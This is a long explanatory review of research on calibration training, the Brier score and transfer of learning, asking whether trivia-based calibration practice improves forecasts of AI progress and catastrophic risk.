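# Does probability calibration training transfer to forecasting AI progress and risk?

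## What calibration is and what it would mean for it to transfer

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often those things turn out to be true. Of everything a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happens. Most people are miscalibrated when psychologists first test them, usually because they are overconfident, and calibration training is meant to correct this. A trainee typically answers many trivia questions, states how likely each answer is to be right, and then sees how those probabilities compare with the share of answers that were right.

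People also give probabilities for questions about artificial intelligence, such as how well next year's systems will do on a test, when machines will outperform most professionals, and whether AI will kill a large part of humanity. Nobody can practise on those questions in an afternoon, because the answers are not yet known. If good calibration on trivia carried over to them, a few hours of practice would make such forecasts more trustworthy. Whether it does is an empirical question, and researchers have tested some parts of it much better than others.

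### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), defines a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the statements to which they give a 70% probability prove true, and likewise for every other probability. A single miss doesn't show poor calibration, since a person who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. But someone who gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 prove true, has made a mistake.

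To check a person's calibration, a researcher groups their answers into bins by stated probability, such as 60% to 69%, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of statements that were true. A person is overconfident if only 70% of their "80%" statements are true, and underconfident if 95% are. The check needs many answers because chance affects the results. A perfectly calibrated person who says 70% fifty times will be right 35 times on average, but chance alone could plausibly produce anything from about 29 to 41.

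A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) use an example from earlier work: a doctor who, before every birth, gives a 50% chance that the baby will be a boy. About half the babies are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless to the parents. The doctor lacks resolution (which Stone and Opel call discrimination), meaning how well a forecaster separates what will happen from what will not. Another doctor who always announced "certainly a boy" or "certainly a girl", and was right more often than chance but wrong often enough to be badly overconfident, would have some resolution but poor calibration.

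### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

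Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add up the squared gaps for every possible answer to a question. This doubles the score on a yes/no question, so a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.50 instead of 0.25.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

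Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between each probability the forecaster used and how often the events given that probability happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between that frequency and the base rate (the share of all the events that happened), averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

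Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them turns out to be yes. The forecaster says 90% on 50 questions, of which 35 (70%) turn out to be yes, and 10% on the other 50, of which 15 (30%) turn out to be yes. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.01 for each of the 70 forecasts that leaned the right way and 0.81 for each of the 30 that leaned the wrong way. The average is 0.25, the same as for someone who said 50% every time. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, the squared gaps would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average 0.21.

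| What the forecaster says | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The forecaster in the top row knows something that the one in the middle row does not, but overconfidence raises the top forecaster's score by exactly as much as the knowledge lowers it. The forecaster in the bottom row has the same knowledge as the one in the top row and sorts the questions into the same two groups. Only the probabilities change, and changing them takes no further learning about the subject. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that, in general, calibration error is the amount by which the score would fall if someone replaced each stated probability with the frequency at which the events given that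 probability happened.

Another person could make that replacement afterwards, which is called recalibration. Either way, the correction in the example comes from the answers to the same 100 questions. Anyone who applies it to new questions assumes that they resemble the old ones, and for forecasts about AI, that assumption is most of what is in dispute.

The decomposition also explains why raw Brier scores shouldn't be compared across subjects. If only 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who knows only the base rate and always says 5% will score about 0.05. If half the events happen, someone who knows only the base rate and always says 50% will score 0.25. A forecaster with a lower score on AI questions than on trivia may simply have faced easier questions.

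### Probability questions and range questions

All the examples so far ask for a probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues use absinthe to illustrate different ways of asking for one. A researcher can ask how likely it is that absinthe is a precious stone, or ask whether it is a precious stone or a liqueur and how sure the person is of the choice. In the two-choice version, the stated confidence never falls below 50%, since a person who is less sure than that should pick the other answer.

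Range questions ask for a quantity. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives the length of the Nile as a typical example. The person names a low figure and a high one, and should be 90% sure that the truth lies between them. Over many such questions, 90% of the ranges should contain the right answer. In the studies the paper cites, fewer than half did. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that even ranges meant to miss only 2% of the time missed between 20% and 50% of the time.

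How well calibrated people are depends partly on the format of the question. In experiments published in 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found far more overconfidence when people gave ranges than when they chose between two answers. Some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given what people knew. The overconfidence also varied with the subject of the questions and with how the researchers asked for the range. So a trainee who has learned to attach the right confidence to two-choice answers may not have learned to give ranges of the right width, even about the same facts.

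### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, call it near when the tasks are very similar, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old model's. They call it far when the tasks look unrelated, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics. They caution that these labels are intuitive and that there is no strict way to measure the distance between tasks.

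Research on far transfer has been discouraging. In the 1920s the psychologist E. L. Thorndike tested the belief that Latin disciplines the mind, and found that pupils who had taken it did no better in their other subjects. Later experimenters gave people two puzzles with the same logical structure but different stories. Most people did not notice the connection, but could use what they had learned from the first puzzle once someone pointed it out.

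Calibration may be more likely to transfer than Latin. Trainees learn partly about themselves, for instance that when they feel 90% sure, they are right 70% of the time. People take that feeling with them to every subject. Perkins and Salomon also describe a review of attempts to teach memory strategies to children with learning disabilities. Most produced no transfer, but in the successful ones, the teachers had also taught the children to monitor their own thinking, which seemed to make the difference. Calibration training is largely practice in this kind of monitoring.

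But the right correction may differ from one subject to the next. Stone and Opel describe the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on questions they get right 80% of the time or more. Suppose the forecaster in the table has learned from hard trivia to say 70% whenever 90% feels right, and 30% whenever 10% does, and then moves to a subject where the old feelings were accurate. Sticking to the new rule there raises the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Perkins and Salomon call it negative transfer when learning in one context harms performance in another.

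A good test of transfer would therefore measure calibration error on a task that nobody trained for, and compare trained people with untrained ones. It would also have to be specific about how the new task differs from the old. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of transfer research, distinguishes nine dimensions along which learning can travel, and concludes that it makes no sense to estimate one overall figure for far transfer. For a person who has practised on trivia and now faces a question about AI, these differences matter most:

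- The subject is new, and the forecaster may know much more or much less about it than about general knowledge.
- The format may change from a choice between two answers to a range, a date or a very small probability.
- The horizon, the time until the answer is known, stretches from seconds to years or decades. The answer to a trivia question already exists, so the only doubt is about what the person knows. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, point out that many important decisions involve chance as well, and forecasts of AI do too.
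- Feedback becomes scarce. A trivia trainee can get hundreds of right answers (outcome feedback) in one sitting, along with a summary of how confidence compared with accuracy (performance feedback). Someone who forecasts AI over decades may wait years for either.
- The event may have no precedent, which leaves the forecaster without an obvious base rate.
- It may be impossible ever to score the answer.

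### Three kinds of AI forecast

How many of these differences apply depends on what the forecaster is predicting. The fewest apply to near-term benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on a benchmark that measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The subject is new, but the answer is a number, forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, and the outcome will be known within the year.

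The date of a broad capability is harder to forecast. The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert thought the most likely timing was around 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Scoring that forecast could take decades, and it depends on the panel's opinion of whether the definition has been met. Definitions also vary. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, the community's estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030 in a 2026 snapshot,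 but the question was worded differently.

Calibration is also hard to check for forecasts of catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. At most one of those conditions will come about, so at least one of the two forecasts can never be scored. If there is no catastrophe by 2050, people who said 1% and people who said 10% will both have correctly called it unlikely, and a single outcome can't show which of them was calibrated. Metaculus users also put a 1% chance on human extinction within five years of AGI, and nobody would be alive to score that forecast if the extinction happened.

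One reason people give for trusting forecasters on all three is their record on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models. It introduces a dashboard of the models' estimates of catastrophic risk and cites their near-superforecaster accuracy as grounds for using them. This reasoning holds only if skill on questions that people can score carries over to questions that they mostly can't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how quickly the success of AI forecasters declines on less traditional questions, and describes AI progress as an anomaly on which normally reliable techniques seem to fail. Human forecasters have had trouble with AI progress too. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters underestimated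 the past 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did.

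## What calibration training changes in a forecaster

Training could improve a person's calibration in two ways. They might become less confident about everything, saying 70% wherever they used to say 80%. Or they might get better at judging how likely each answer is to be right, which psychologists call metacognitive monitoring.

Calibration training may improve a person's self-monitoring or just lower their confidence in general. Either change looks like success on the questions trainers usually ask, because most people start out overconfident on them. On a new subject, better self-monitoring would correct confidence that was too high or too low. A general drop in confidence would cause negative transfer, making calibration worse wherever the person was already calibrated or underconfident.

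### The steps of a modern course

Hubbard Decision Research sells an online course called Calibrated Probability Assessments. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes its six video modules, which take three to four hours. All the practice questions are about general knowledge. Half are true-or-false questions, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is, and the trainee gives an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The other half ask about a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and the trainee gives a range that they are 90% sure contains it.

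The trainee first takes a benchmark test with ten questions of each kind. A video then explains overconfidence, and the trainee sees the right answers. The trainee also sees how their results compare with what good calibration would have produced and with the average for earlier trainees.

Trainees next learn the equivalent-bet test, which helps them put a number on a vague feeling. Suppose a trainee says they are 80% sure of an answer. They imagine they can try to win $1,000 either by betting that their answer is right or by spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower the number. If they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it. They repeat the choice with each new number until they have no preference. For a 90% range, they test each end separately, adjusting the figures until they are 95% sure that the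 truth lies above the low one and 95% sure that it lies below the high one.

Most people who apply this test to their ranges prefer the wheel, so they widen the range, but not by enough. Trainees therefore learn to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them. For example, a trainee might first place Shakespeare's birth between 1000 and 1900, then move both ends inward until the two bets seem equally good. The trainee then imagines that the answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and adjusts it. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem.

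The rest of the course is mostly practice with feedback. By the end, the trainee has taken six tests and answered 200 questions. On the longer tests, calibrated people usually capture the truth in 17 to 19 of their 20 ranges, and anyone who captures it in fewer than 14 is probably overconfident. On the 20 true/false statements, the number of right answers should be within two of the number the trainee's confidence implied. This check is rough, because a perfectly calibrated person who was 75% sure of every answer would fail it about one time in five by chance.

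### Lower confidence on both kinds of question

Kelly and Mandel tested the course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. About a week before the training, and again a day or two after it, the analysts answered 20 true/false and 20 range questions about the populations of large cities. The study had no control group, but the researchers had used an earlier experiment to match the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity.

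On the range questions, the analysts began very overconfident and improved a great deal, but they were still overconfident after the course. Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the truth less than half the time before the course, and between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the time after it. The effect size, which is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person, was 1.17 for the fall in overconfidence. It was 1.05 for the fall in miscalibration, which is the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy regardless of direction. Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

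On the true/false questions, by contrast, the analysts began underconfident and became more so, with an effect size of 0.37. Their miscalibration also grew slightly (0.22), though that could be due to chance. They got 80% of the answers right before the course and 76% after it, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other. The correlation between the two changes was −0.06 for miscalibration and −0.10 for bias (the signed gap between confidence and accuracy), and neither differs reliably from zero.

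Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their self-monitoring. They argue that better self-monitoring should have raised confidence on the true/false questions, and that people who had acquired it should have improved on both kinds of question. They also think the course material warns more about overconfidence than underconfidence. Trainees hear several times that they are probably overconfident. The tables that explain their scores have rows for slight and extreme overconfidence, but only for slight underconfidence. In a premortem, trainees are asked only for reasons why an answer might be wrong.

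Kelly and Mandel's analysts became more underconfident, which is hard to explain away even without a control group. Practice alone can change how people judge themselves, but in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people who began underconfident became less so, even without feedback. The second set of true/false questions may have been slightly harder, but the hard–easy effect would then have pushed the analysts towards overconfidence.

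The claim about self-monitoring is less well supported. With only 20 questions of each kind, a person who is right 80% of the time can easily score nine points higher or lower by luck, which could hide a real link between the two improvements. Kelly and Mandel also measured only the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so an analyst could have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones without changing that gap.

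### When lower confidence does harm

An underconfident forecaster's 80% claims might come true 90% of the time. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.04 for claims that come true and 0.64 for those that don't, so the Brier score averages 0.10. If the forecaster says 70% about the same claims after a course, the squared gaps become 0.09 and 0.49, and the score worsens to 0.13. The same change improves the score from 0.28 to 0.25 for an overconfident forecaster whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time.

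Better self-monitoring can help even a person who is already calibrated. Suppose someone says 80% about every claim, and 80% of the claims come true, for a Brier score of 0.16. Then they learn to tell which half of the claims are 95% likely and which half are 65% likely. Their average confidence is still 80%, but their score improves to 0.14. Raising or lowering all their original forecasts by the same amount would have made the original score worse.

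Mandel and a colleague had earlier examined more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Analysts may have a reason to hedge, since a vague forecast attracts less blame when it fails. Kelly and Mandel think analysts' real forecasts resemble the true/false questions more than the ranges. If so, a course that makes the Canadian analysts less confident could make those forecasts worse. Their underconfidence also makes analysts an unusual group to test, and people who began overconfident on both kinds of question might have improved on both.

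### What different kinds of feedback do

The Hubbard course has so many parts that its results can't show which of them matter. Stone and Opel compared two kinds of training in a controlled experiment. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history, and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Then 29 students received performance feedback, which was a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice. Another 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the periods, and the remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. Half the slides in each set were hard and half easy.

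| Slides and training | Overconfidence, in points | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Hard, lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Hard, no training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.187 → 0.176 |
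| Easy, lecture | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.152 |
| Easy, no training | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides, but the difference from the untrained group was barely statistically significant. On the easy slides, it left students slightly underconfident, though the difference from the untrained group could be due to chance. It did not improve resolution. These results may reflect the experimenter's advice to avoid extreme probabilities. Graphs of the students' answers show that they rarely said 0% or 100% after receiving this advice and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. Any particular probability they gave was only slightly better calibrated than the same probability from the other groups.

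The lecture raised the share of hard slides that students got right from 57% to 71%, but their average confidence also rose, from about 75% to about 90%. Stone and Opel suspect the lecturer made the features of each period sound more reliable than they were, so students reasonably assumed they had learned more than they had. Even so, the lecture improved the Brier score on the hard slides more than performance feedback did, and only the lecture's improvement was clearly larger than the untrained group's. Someone who studies a subject to forecast it may therefore become both more accurate and more overconfident.

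Other experiments suggest that people change their use of the probability scale abruptly. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three, some learned only the outcomes, while others received feedback on their calibration, their resolution, or the components of a different breakdown of their score. Only calibration feedback improved calibration, and all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study, most of the gain from a long course of training came immediately after the first session. Such sudden improvement is what one would expect if people had learned a simple rule, such as to avoid extreme probabilities, though it doesn't rule out a new skill.

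A few practice questions can be enough to lower people's confidence. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the right answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not see them were overconfident. Five questions can hardly have taught people to monitor their own knowledge, but seeing their mistakes could have made them more cautious.

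Researchers disagree about how much outcome feedback, which tells forecasters only what happened, helps. It had very little effect in Benson and Önkal's experiment. But Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, found that every type of feedback they tried improved calibration, including outcome feedback.

Some feedback schemes have no detectable effect on calibration. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the more populous of two cities and said how confident they were. One group received no feedback, and another learned whether each answer was right. A third group also received a score for every answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of their overconfidence or underconfidence. The scoring formula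 came from Greenberg's *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) and was designed to be intuitive for trainees. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People with a more open-minded thinking style were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

These experiments were much larger than Stone and Opel's, so their null result deserves weight. But it applies to automated scores and summaries, whereas Stone and Opel's students had an experimenter who explained the graph and suggested what to change. Automation itself may not be the obstacle. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training in their app modestly reduced overconfidence,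 though they describe the study as exploratory.

### Whether people can learn to judge their own knowledge

Researchers suspected long ago that training might only teach people to state lower probabilities. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, pointed out that feedback, or a request for reasons against one's answer, could work as a hint to be less confident. They worried that people who took the hint on hard questions would then be badly underconfident on easy ones. To avoid giving the hint, they had 175 people sort 50 questions into three to six piles by how sure they were, and then give each pile a probability. This was meant to make people think about what they knew before they thought about numbers, but it made almost no difference. People with only three piles claimed certainty half as often as people who answered in the usual way. Across the whole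 experiment, though, people who claimed certainty were still wrong about 20% of the time.

The best evidence that self-monitoring can improve comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). In eight online training sessions, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 75% right, so getting better at the task itself could not explain any gain. One group received feedback as points for matching their confidence to their accuracy, and the other for their skill at the task. The first group became better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Their Brier scores improved compared with the other group's, even on a memory task that neither group had practised.

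Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the gain appeared abruptly at the start of training, with no reliable further gain over the eight sessions. They suspected that it came from the introduction of points, which were absent from the baseline session. The scoring also did not match the instructions. Participants were told that the lowest rating meant "very low confidence", which most people would take to mean a guess, with a 50% chance of being right, but the scoring formula treated it as certainty of being wrong. This gave people a reason to use higher ratings, and their confidence jumped. Training can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it, depending on what it rewards.

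When Rouy and colleagues fixed both problems and repeated the training, they found moderate evidence that it did not improve self-monitoring. The result isn't conclusive, because the new sample had only 18 people and was compared with the original control group. Small gains would also be hard to detect. Rahnev (2025) found that most measures of this ability have poor test–retest reliability, so the same person can score quite differently on different occasions.

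A broader review, *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is more encouraging. It combined 46 articles and found average improvements of 0.49 standard deviations in bias and 0.33 in how well people told their right answers from their wrong ones. But it covers many kinds of mental training, and children as well as adults, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a few hours of practice with probabilities.

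Trainees therefore probably bring mainly a habit of lower confidence to a new subject. Their self-monitoring may also improve, but nobody has shown that a short calibration course has this effect. The habit may well transfer easily, since applying it takes no knowledge of the new subject. It would help people who are overconfident about AI but harm those who are underconfident about it. To find out whether a course has taught anything more than this habit, researchers need to test trainees on questions where they start out underconfident. Kelly and Mandel did this by luck, because they had expected their analysts to be overconfident on both kinds of question.

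## Whether training on trivia carries over to other subjects

Only a few experiments have trained people's calibration on one task and then measured it on another. In most of them, calibration also improved on the second task, but less than on the practised one. Changing the question format seems to affect transfer at least as much as changing the subject.

### Small changes to the task

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran two experiments. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first session. The same was true in the second experiment, which had only three sessions. About a third of all the trainees already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, so they had less to gain.

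The trainees practised on two-choice general-knowledge questions and then tried several other tasks, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff listed in a 1982 review with Phillips. Their calibration improved modestly on questions that were harder or easier than the practice questions, covered different subjects, or had four possible answers instead of two. It did not improve on range questions or on judging from handwriting samples whether the writer was European or American.

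The failure on range questions makes sense if trainees mainly learn to state lower probabilities. When a question asks for a 90% range, the probability is fixed and people can only move the ends of the range. Two-choice practice doesn't teach them how far to move them. This matters for AI because people often forecast the arrival of a capability as a range of dates. The failure on handwriting is harder to explain because that task kept the two-choice format, though it required people to judge by eye instead of recalling facts.

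An older experiment suggests that varied practice may help. In 1961 J. K. Adams and P. A. Adams trained people on a series of tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a task they had not practised, though by less. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) suggests that seeing the same principle in several settings makes it easier to recognise in a new one. A course that uses only general-knowledge questions lacks that variety.

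The benefits of training can also last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested 15 of the 24 trainees on 500 general-knowledge questions three months to a year after their training. Twelve untrained people and eight researchers who had studied calibration but had not taken the training took the same test.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
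|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in points | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers called certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row shows how much people's confidence rose from hard questions to easy ones, as a fraction of how much their accuracy rose. The trainees had the lowest calibration error, but their confidence responded to difficulty no better than untrained people's did.

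Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspect that the trainees were partly lucky. The trainees got 67% right, the same as in their last practice session, so the habits they had learned happened to suit the new test. The results imply that trainees would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 63% right, and untrained people on one where they got about 78% right. Training seems to have changed the difficulty at which people's confidence was about right, without making them better at noticing how hard a question was. Fischhoff and colleagues took some reassurance from the modest transfer in the original experiments, but this later test suggests that transfer depends on the new questions being about as hard as the old ones.

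The eight researchers, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, had all read about overconfidence, and all were underconfident. But their confidence followed the difficulty of the questions more closely than anyone else's. So people can match their confidence to difficulty better than the trainees did, although eight volunteers can't show whether studying calibration was the cause.

### From facts to memories of an event

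Courts want well-calibrated witnesses but cannot train them on the crime itself. In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) tested whether feedback about general knowledge would help. They showed 96 students a film clip of about three minutes, then asked them 50 four-choice general-knowledge questions. Two days later, the students answered 50 similar questions about the clip.

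Before the second test, a third of the students read that they had been overconfident on the first, another third read only that most people tend to be overconfident, and the rest received no message about confidence. Students who read either message were 56% confident on average and overconfident by 6 points, compared with 69% and 17 points for those who read neither. Overconfidence was 2 points among students who read the personal message and 10 among those who read the general one, but this difference could be due to chance.

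The lower confidence clearly carried over from trivia to eyewitness memory. But the general message contained nothing about the student's own answers, so much of the effect may have needed no training. This is somewhat surprising because Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report on research that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and others did for the US Navy, had concluded from earlier studies that warnings alone do not reduce overconfidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose put their warning on the first page of the new questionnaire, which may have helped.

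Neither message detectably improved calibration error or resolution. The result for resolution is consistent with students simply lowering their stated confidence. The result for calibration error is less informative, because students could choose from 16 confidence levels and gave only about three answers at each. If nothing else had changed, cutting overconfidence from 17 points to 6 should have reduced calibration error by about 0.025. Calibration error typically differed between students by about three times that much, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed the improvement.

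Bornstein and Zickafoose also looked at whether people who are well calibrated on one subject tend to be well calibrated on another. In an earlier experiment, 117 students answered general-knowledge questions and then questions about two people who had visited their class. The correlation between their calibration scores on the two tests was 0.38, compared with 0.32 in the film experiment. For overconfidence, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17. Even at 0.34, overconfidence on trivia accounted for only 12% of the variation in overconfidence about the witnessed event. Noise in both tests probably lowers these correlations, but a good score on one trivia test is still weak evidence that someone's probabilities are reliable on other subjects.

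### From general knowledge to a profession

Oil companies employ engineers and geologists with many specialities, and writing a calibration course for each would take a lot of work. Babadimas and colleagues therefore tested whether training on general knowledge would improve calibration on questions about petroleum engineering. Their participants were 54 students and recent graduates in that field.

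Participants answered every question with a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. One general-knowledge question was how many countries the Nile crosses. One petroleum question was how many times greater the Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) of a stiff sandstone is than that of coal. After a first general-knowledge test, 25 people received a document by email that explained overconfidence, plotted their ranges against the right answers, and encouraged wider ranges. The other 29 received no feedback. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a petroleum test.

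The trained group's ranges contained the truth 42% of the time on the first test, 59% on the second general-knowledge test and 50% on the petroleum test. The control group stayed at around half on all three. So the training worked on general knowledge, though it left people far short of 80%. Whether it worked on petroleum questions depends on the comparison:

- Compared with its own first test, the trained group did 8 points better on petroleum questions. This was about half of its improvement on general knowledge, and was statistically significant (p = 0.023).
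- Compared with the control group, it did no better on petroleum questions. The two groups' scores were almost identical (p = 0.87).

The comparisons disagree because the trained group started slightly below the control group. If its members really were worse calibrated at the start, the training may have raised them to the controls' level, which would count as partial transfer. If they were only unlucky on the first test, they would probably have done better on the next one even without training. The initial gap was small enough to be luck (p = 0.36). A fairer test would compare how much each group changed between the first test and the petroleum test. The paper compares the groups' changes only across all three tests, where the improvement on general knowledge could account for the whole result.

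Babadimas and colleagues conclude that any transfer was incomplete. This conclusion is tentative because the study was small and the groups were not cleanly separated. The researchers moved two people into the control group after they failed a quiz on the training document. Also, 72% of the control group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. This imbalance may not have mattered much, since people who had taken the course were no better calibrated than the others. That result is also some evidence against a single course having a lasting effect.

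The paper's explanation for the incomplete transfer is recognition failure, which means that people don't realise something they have learned applies to a new problem. This happened with the two puzzles that shared a logical structure. Petroleum questions look different from trivia, and students may think differently about their own field, so they may not have realised that their trivia training applied.

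If this is right, a reminder to apply the training should improve transfer, and Babadimas and colleagues propose testing that. Bornstein and Zickafoose's students had such a reminder at the top of their questionnaire, and their confidence fell. People who take a calibration course to forecast AI would also be unlikely to forget why they took it. Another possible explanation is that the petroleum students remembered the advice but decided they needed it less in a field they had studied. They would have been wrong, since the control group was just as overconfident about petroleum as about general knowledge, but a reminder alone might not have changed their minds.

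### From known answers to future events

All these experiments used questions whose answers were already known. In the football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, however, students trained on generic questions and then forecast games that had not yet been played. The more challenging training reduced their overconfidence and modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. The researchers conclude that generic training can carry over to another subject, and report that no earlier study had found anything similar. They call the result a proof of concept because the effect was modest.

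This conclusion relies on coarsened exact matching. Researchers sort people into broad groups by background characteristics, such as age band or level of experience, and compare trained with untrained people only within the same group. They leave out anyone who has no counterpart. This limits how much those characteristics can distort the comparison, so it is more convincing than a simple comparison of averages.

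But matching can't correct for differences that the researchers did not measure. If the students with the more challenging training were also more diligent or knew more about football, the training would look more effective than it was. Matching also can't show whether the students learned anything beyond giving less extreme probabilities. The tournament lasted 11 weeks, so the students could see how their earlier forecasts had turned out. The training may have helped them learn from those results, which would be useful but is different from applying a skill they already had to a new subject.

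Martin and Mandel tested almost ten times as many people and found that their feedback did not help even on the questions people were practising, which is a further reason for caution. Their training was different, so the findings don't contradict each other, but one modest positive result is a weak basis for expecting half an hour of practice to improve anyone's forecasts.

There is better evidence that people judge the near future much as they judge facts. Perceptronics describes three experiments in which Fischhoff and Don MacGregor asked people to predict events in the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and to say how confident they were. Their calibration was almost the same as in earlier answers to similarly difficult questions about past facts. Another team had found less overconfidence about future events, but its questions about the future were also easier.

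So a trainee who moves from trivia to next month's news may not have to learn a new way of judging confidence. This makes transfer more plausible, but the experiments did not test training, and a month is much shorter than the horizons of many AI forecasts.

### People who are well calibrated in their own field

Weather forecasters show how good calibration can become. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined nearly 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years in the 1970s and found that it rained almost exactly as often as the forecasters had predicted. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities for the same kind of event every day and soon found out what happened.

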